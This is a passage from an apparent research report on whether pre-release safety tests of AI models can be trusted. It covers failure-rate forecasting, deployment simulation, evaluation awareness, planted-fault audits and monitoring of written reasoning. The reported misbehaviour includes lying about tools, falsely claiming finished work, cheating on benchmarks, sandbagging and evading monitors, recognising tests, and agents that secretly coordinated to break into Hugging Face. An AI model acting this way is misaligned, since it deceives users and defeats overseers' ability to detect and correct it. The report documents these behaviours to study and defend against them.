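(The paper's last line reverses the sign of b, but this version follows from the line before it.) The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the fitted line to the number of prompts expected after release.

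This means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the riskiest 1% start at a failure chance of 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% at 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 at n = 100 to 6.91 at n = 1,000, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, it falls to 5.18 at n = 10,000 and 3.89 at n = 100,000, which correspond to failure chances of about 0.6% and 2%. Over 100,000 prompts, a developer could therefore expect to meet one with a failure chance of about 2%, even though the riskiest prompt in the test had a chance of only about 0.1%.

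Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse, using four Claude models and generated prompts that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. In a safety test, it is worse to forecast too low than too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

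A second experiment is more relevant to alignment. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. There, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The paper also acknowledges that picking an option from a list differs from taking an action with real tools.

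The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same mix as those in the test. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations is a hundred-thousandfold increase, and nobody has shown that the method's straight-line extrapolation holds that far.

Cost is another obstacle, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt is expensive. For most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead. Angell and colleagues offer a better shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, sample answers from that version, and give each answer x the weight

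(probability of x under the real model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version).

To estimate how often the real model fails, the tester averages the weights of all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the real model to produce a lie, that lie counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to measure a failure chance of about one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, though only on two small models and 20 leading questions for each trait. The tester needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

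### Replaying past conversations

A company that already has a chatbot on the market can use past conversations to see what its users are likely to ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that reuses these conversations, and a longer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the details.

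Software first removes account links and identifying details from recent conversations with the current model. The researchers then pick messages at random from these conversations, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked ChatGPT to look up a train time, the new model gets the same request and history, and the researchers can see whether it looks the time up or only claims to.

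An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers add anything important to their list, write grading instructions for each item and then leave those instructions unchanged. The forecast for a behaviour, such as lying about tools, is the share of replies that the grader marks as showing it. After release, the same grader scores a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates. The method's best feature is probably that it produces a number that anyone can later prove wrong, which few safety tests do.

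Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with reasoning versions of the models. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API use, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe ordinary consumer chat.

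Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine cover dishonesty, evasion of work and remarks about being tested, and are closer to what this report calls alignment failures. The table gives their reported rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns show how well the forecast for GPT-5.4 matched what happened.

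| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
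| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of working | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

By the rule of three, most of these failures are common enough to find without an enormous sample. Lying about tools, for example, occurs in 207 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 cases. But the sample has to resemble real use, and hand-written tests seldom do.

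The method did best at forecasting lying about tools, predicting almost exactly a rate that roughly tripled between the two models. Its worst forecast was for the browser trick, which it put 21 times too low. The forecast for made-up facts was also seriously wrong, because it was less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, while the real rate rose. Across all the releases studied, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

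### What the forecasts were better than

OpenAI compared the simulation with two prediction methods that need fewer resources. The first uses Challenging Prompts, which are past conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these for system cards and release decisions, but the prompts cover only nine of the harmful-content behaviours. The second assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one.

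The simulation did best on large changes. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both the simulation and Challenging Prompts could predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them. Challenging Prompts did so for seven, about as many as would be expected by chance. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were closer than Challenging Prompts' for all four large changes that both methods could predict.

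The simulation is much less impressive when compared with an assumption of no change. It was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but slightly worse overall on the statistical score the team had chosen in advance. Eleven behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. A release team can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much, so it can't choose to trust the simulation only for those. Still, a developer who assumed no change would have missed the tripling of lies about tools, which is the kind of surprise a forecast is meant to catch.

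OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them publicly in advance. According to the paper, the team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts come from this second set, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results, but OpenAI also couldn't have used them in deciding to release GPT-5.4. The first set beat Challenging Prompts on seven of nine behaviours, which was too few to rule out luck. The second set did better at first, but the team later found mistakes in its analysis, and after corrections the set beat Challenging Prompts on six of nine. Because the team made those corrections after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't claim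 the corrected result as confirmation.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates from real use. Differences between the simulated and real rates accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but the paper doesn't test this on a new release.

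Changes in what users asked also mattered, though less. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during those weeks may explain part of this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### The one new misbehaviour

The simulation can also reveal failures that developers never thought to test for. In the months studied, OpenAI knew of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, the automated audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

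This is encouraging, but it's a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed. For GPT-5.4 they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They had calculated in advance that such a result would very probably rule out any new behaviour occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. The audit could have missed a rarer behaviour, and at 100 million replies a day, a rate just below that threshold would still mean nearly 3,000 cases daily.

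### Where deployment simulation falls short

The method's clearest weakness is in measuring very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and at 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would still occur 500 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million conversations.

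Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces. Similar methods exist for simpler problems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that learns which test questions a model tends to get wrong, asks more of those and reweights the results. It measured error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) approaches a rare event in stages. Its method keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's weights, but so far Eshra and colleagues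 have used it only to find endless or repetitive answers. It builds its prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities don't describe what users will meet.

None of this helps estimate failure rates for uses that don't exist yet. If a new model is the first that can control a user's computer, old chats contain no requests to do that.

The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the test would miss a new model that leads a user astray gradually over fifty messages. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments, but its estimates did not meaningfully improve, possibly because most of the behaviours on its list show up in a single reply.

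Agents that use tools are harder to replay than chatbots. One coding task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the second model had all the extra material, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when it had none.

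When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions this way, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched those from real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the judge and the model inventing the responses were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same signs that a response wasn't real.

The grader is a more basic weakness. OpenAI used GPT-5 to score replies both before and after release. If GPT-5 misses a certain kind of lie both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Several of the behaviours are also visible only in the model's chain of thought. The grader can't detect that a model is stating something it believes to be false unless the model's written reasoning shows this, and future models may reason less openly. Replayed conversations do avoid one common distortion, because models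 seldom take them for tests.

Outside testers lack the private conversations that the method relies on. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of older ChatGPT models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they could tell which of two models would behave better on a given measure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would usually have to, appeared to make the estimates for misalignment somewhat worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. An outside tester could therefore use public chats to check whether a developer's published rates are roughly plausible. It's less clear how well this would work for other companies' models, because the WildChat conversations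 came from ChatGPT users and OpenAI checked the forecasts only against its own products.

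## Checking whether the tests can be believed

A model can pass every test before release and still misbehave afterwards. It may have behaved well because it recognised the tests, or the tests may have been unable to detect its fault. More test runs solve neither problem, because the calculations in the last section only cover conditions like those of the test. Testers address the first problem by measuring how often the model recognises that it is being tested, then trying to prevent this and testing again. They check whether a method can detect a fault by planting one and seeing whether auditors find it.

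### Measuring what a model knows

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. The model may behave better than it would with customers because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where it can't do real damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about its graders much like a test whose questions leaked into the training data.

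In the simplest measure, a grader reads the model's chain of thought and counts the transcripts in which the model considers that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the very high setting.

Tests that replay real work make models less likely to notice they are being tested, but some still do. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

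Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly understate how well it recognises tests, because the count misses anything the model leaves unwritten. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from AISI, which found that the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed the models pairs of conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%.

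Direct questions have a different weakness because they raise the idea of a test. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model was thinking about tests while it worked. Direct questions can still help identify what makes a test recognisable. In its earlier study of Claude models, UK AISI summarised real coding tasks from its own staff and ran them in its simulated environment. The models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the original sessions, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. They could still tell the alignment tests from ordinary work, which means they were recognising the tests by their tasks. That is harder to fix, because a test for sabotage has to offer a chance to commit sabotage, and most coding requests don't.

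Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it produces as it reads and writes. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference, called a vector, roughly represents the idea of being in a test. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. In a contrived scenario that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail someone, the oracle's descriptions very often suggested awareness of a test, even where the written reasoning never mentioned one. This measure may overstate how often the model was aware, because the oracle examined 50 randomly chosen points in each transcript and one suggestive description was enough to count the whole transcript.

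Later Claude models show much the same pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model put its awareness of being tested into writing significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity can largely be used to tell tests from real use. Anthropic judges the effect on behaviour to be modest so far. It also found that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness of being tested and of reasoning about grading, some of which the model did not write down.

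### Removing the awareness and testing again

Even if a model often recognizes that it is being tested, this would matter little if it behaved the same when it didn't. A September 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI shows why this is hard to establish. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%.

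Covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while remarks about tests rose by only 2.2, so if both pairs of figures cover the same runs, the extra remarks can't explain most of the improvement. But awareness of being tested could have risen by more without being written down. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, and they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

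One way to check is to discard every case in which a model mentions a test and compare the rest. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but the check can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without writing about it.

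Anthropic tried a more direct method on Opus 4.6. Researchers repeated several alignment evaluations while suppressing the model's internal activity associated with being in a test. Any interference might change a model's behaviour, so for comparison they also suppressed unrelated vectors, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. They set the suppression at roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's output strange.

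Most of the vectors had little effect on the automated audits. The one built from "testing" and "conversation" prompts reduced written awareness of being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour. With that vector suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 under normal conditions, though less than Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mainly from cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, while self-preservation and unprompted deception of users increased less. In separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

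Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real, in which case the ordinary audits were too favourable. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots a malicious request, and it would ask the same question when a real user made one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer would respond to them quite differently.

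The near-zero results also need some caution, because in the blackmail scenario suppression almost eliminated written remarks about tests, but the activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unwritten awareness. Anthropic therefore tested a model that was less aware of the test, but not necessarily one that believed the situation was real.

Research on other models supports the general method but adds two warnings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening the vector made openly available models talk more about being evaluated. The size of the effect varied between models, and strengthening the vector too much damaged their performance. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. *Steering Awareness* (2025) showed that models can be trained to notice this kind of interference, detecting it in up to 95.5% of cases involving concepts that weren't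 in the training. Nobody would train a commercial model this way by accident, so the result only shows what is possible, but testers still can't assume that a model won't notice suppression.

### When Apollo declined to judge a model

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement co-written for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

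This is not the same as a favourable assessment, although a hurried reader could easily mistake "no egregious misalignment" for one. Apollo also saw high levels of written awareness in a model that mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the result to other tests.

Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra later that year, with a similar warning. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo also couldn't see Sol's chain of thought, so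 it couldn't check whether Sol had misbehaved more often only because it was less aware of the test.

### Planting a fault for auditors to find

The other possibility is that the method would have missed the fault anyway. A hospital laboratory can check its work by including a sample it knows is infected. Similarly, alignment researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it.

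Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the first prominent exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. The result was encouraging, but it covered only one fault in one model, and the auditors couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. In a later exercise by another group, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

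*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such trials repeatable by using 56 faulty models and an AI agent as the auditor. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, but others appeared only in certain situations. For example, some models favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others praised everything Anthropic researchers wrote while treating other users normally.

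The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations and through 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked. A model with something to hide presumably wouldn't, so the researchers then trained every model to stop confessing, using a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the two ways of teaching with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

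The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools. The table shows the success rates for some of the 13 sets.

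| What the auditor had | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
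| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of answering a user. A model that has learned to conceal something in its role as an assistant may reveal it outside that role. The tool was useless without a helper, largely because the auditing agent never used it in two thirds of the audits that offered text completion alone.

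Other tools misled the auditor. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it otherwise would, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The auditor found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri and 17 without it, but its success with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37 with Petri. The researchers had used Petri's standard seeds, which focus on high-stakes sabotage, so the result reflects those seeds more than Petri in general. The "honesty" tool made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

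A tool can produce good evidence that the auditor then fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed correctly to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A better detector may therefore help a developer little until someone works out how auditors should use it.

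Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some of the easier targets. With conversation alone, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits of one model. It found the bias in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with two of the tools based on conversation and prompting, used with a helper. On average, internal tools made the auditor slightly worse at investigating models that had received the stronger training against confession.

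How the researchers trained the target mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. For these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 extra tools did worse.

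These success rates make it possible to estimate how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there's a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and that audits of sound models always come back clean. If the audit would find the fault 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

If the audit would find the problem only 22% of the time, the chance that the model has it is still about 8% after a clean audit, so a clean result for the hardest kind of model to audit should barely change anyone's estimate.

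AuditBench's rates don't apply directly to a commercial release. The auditor was a small model with a limited budget, and a skilled team working for weeks should do better. But allowing ten guesses is lenient, since a real auditor with ten theories would still have to find out which one was true. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training. They don't know which of their four types most resembles a future commercial model. Until someone does, it seems safest to judge an auditing method by how it performs on the hardest type.

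### Whether the written reasoning is still evidence

Many of these checks rely on the chain of thought. Graders use it to count how often the model mentions tests, and auditors use it to tell deliberate bad behaviour from mistakes. Both uses work only if the chain of thought reflects how the model reaches its answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that this evidence has become weaker. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When told to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage they missed. These tests mostly measured what Astra can do on request, and in OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

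To measure how well a model can control its written reasoning, researchers give it a problem and a rule about how to write the reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can't follow the rule probably can't disguise its reasoning well either. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared passages of similar length. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the rate rose so much, but it is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by directly grading the chain of thought during training.

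Astra's reasoning is less readable than Sol's mostly because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is often short and sometimes empty. In most of OpenAI's test settings, the difference shrinks or disappears when Astra writes at greater length, but in some a gap remains. In one set of health questions, researchers added a patient's opinion to see whether it influenced the answers. It did, but Astra's reasoning gave other grounds that looked independent of the patient's view, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect any influence.

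OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If it doesn't, it should still have to write down its reasoning for tasks it can't do without writing. However, the range of tasks it can do without written reasoning has grown, and AISI's results suggest that the length of these tasks may have increased about tenfold.

Anthropic has seen similar changes. In tests that instructed a model to carry out a secret side task, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contained information in a hidden code. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from mathematics problems and another on paraphrases, which would have destroyed most such codes. The two copies scored about the same, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the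 words, at least in mathematics.

A developer can also watch what a model does. Deleting a database looks suspicious whatever reasoning led to it, and monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Actions are much less informative when a model misbehaves by doing a job badly, because a poor experiment may look exactly the same whether the model sabotaged it or tried its best.

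Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes outside experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several of them worried less about the effect on Astra itself than that other companies might take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. The blog post *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job. OpenAI says it won't let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

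### One model, three estimates of its ability

Misbehaviour can also spoil a test meant to measure something else. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

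Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. To choose between them, it would need to know whether Sol could have solved the tasks without cheating, which the cheating attempts don't show.

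METR nevertheless found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had detected others in internal use and told METR about them. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also warned that it might become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

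GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks later, came close to that description. In OpenAI's tests it misbehaved less than Sol, recognised tests more often and wrote less revealing reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything, since a model that really had improved would also misbehave less. OpenAI has some evidence of real improvement from a test it built after Astra's training had finished, in which models met a barrier such as a message denying them access. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra couldn't have learned the answers to that test in training, but it could still have recognised it as a test.

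AISI's results also count against the idea that Astra was concealing its faults. It sometimes attacked outside systems in AISI's simulation, even though it often noted in its reasoning that the situation might not be real. A model trying to impress its testers would have avoided such attacks. Astra's behaviour looks more like a tendency that OpenAI's tests had failed to bring out.

### Could a capable model pass everything?

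Some researchers argue that no set of tests can show that a sufficiently capable model is aligned. Suppose a model has a goal that its developer would reject, and understands that revealing it would lead to retraining. If the model can recognise every test, it will behave well in all of them. A well-aligned model would produce the same results, so the developer can't use them to tell the two apart. Better test scenarios help only until the model learns to recognise them too.

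The argument is valid, but it requires a lot of the model, which must keep a consistent goal, recognise tests with few mistakes and never reveal its intentions across thousands of separate conversations that mostly share no memory. The model could behave well whenever it's unsure whether it's being tested, but then it would have to behave well in most real work too. That would reduce the harm it does, although a model that waited for one rare and valuable opportunity could still be very dangerous.

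Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 with simulated scenarios, studies of its internals, monitoring of pilot use and outside tests. According to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from all of these combined. A model that controls what it writes may still reveal such goals in its activations, and one that passes every staged test may reveal them during real work.

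Combining methods can correct conclusions drawn from a transcript or a single internal measurement. In one case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a calculation, 492 instead of 491, and the model wrote that the tool had returned 491. From the transcript alone, this might have been a lie. Anthropic traced the model's internal processing and found that it had already worked out the right answer and used that instead of the tool's output. Yet after writing 491, the model showed internal activity associated with deception, which suggests that it then recognised its report as misleading.

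Using several test methods gives less protection if they tend to miss the same faults. If three methods each miss a certain fault half the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases. If they always miss it together, all three will miss it in 50% of cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to a later Anthropic assessment. Most of the models that judged Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper concludes that Anthropic was more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

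AuditBench gives some support to both the argument and the reply to it. Petri and ordinary conversation were good at finding different behaviours, which supports the reply, but nearly every tool did badly on the hardest models. Apollo's part of the outside testing of Opus 4.6 produced no conclusion. Anthropic also concedes that its checks could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

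Anthropic's reply still seems more convincing for the models of early 2026. Those models made frequent mistakes on long tasks, and nobody has shown one keeping up a hidden goal through an assessment this broad. But the reply depends on limits to what models can do, and two of those limits have since weakened. Newer models are better at recognising tests and reveal less in their written reasoning. A developer would need to check the claim again before repeating it for a new model. The most direct check would be to plant a fault in a copy of the model due for release and have people who don't know what the fault is run the whole assessment on that copy.

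## Failures during training, testing and internal use

Developers run the tests described so far mainly to decide whether to release a model. But a model that can operate computers acts on real machines during training, testing and internal use, and can do harm at each stage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a check just before public release would not have applied to it.

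### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent is given a program with a specified weakness and must build a working attack. It proves its success by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the test in sandboxes but without the filters that would block such work for customers, because it wanted to measure its models' full capability.

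An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. Sol was also involved, running with fewer safeguards than the version on sale.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators had warned of this, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the agents not to give up, and those that couldn't solve their task honestly looked for another way to pass.

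OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest.

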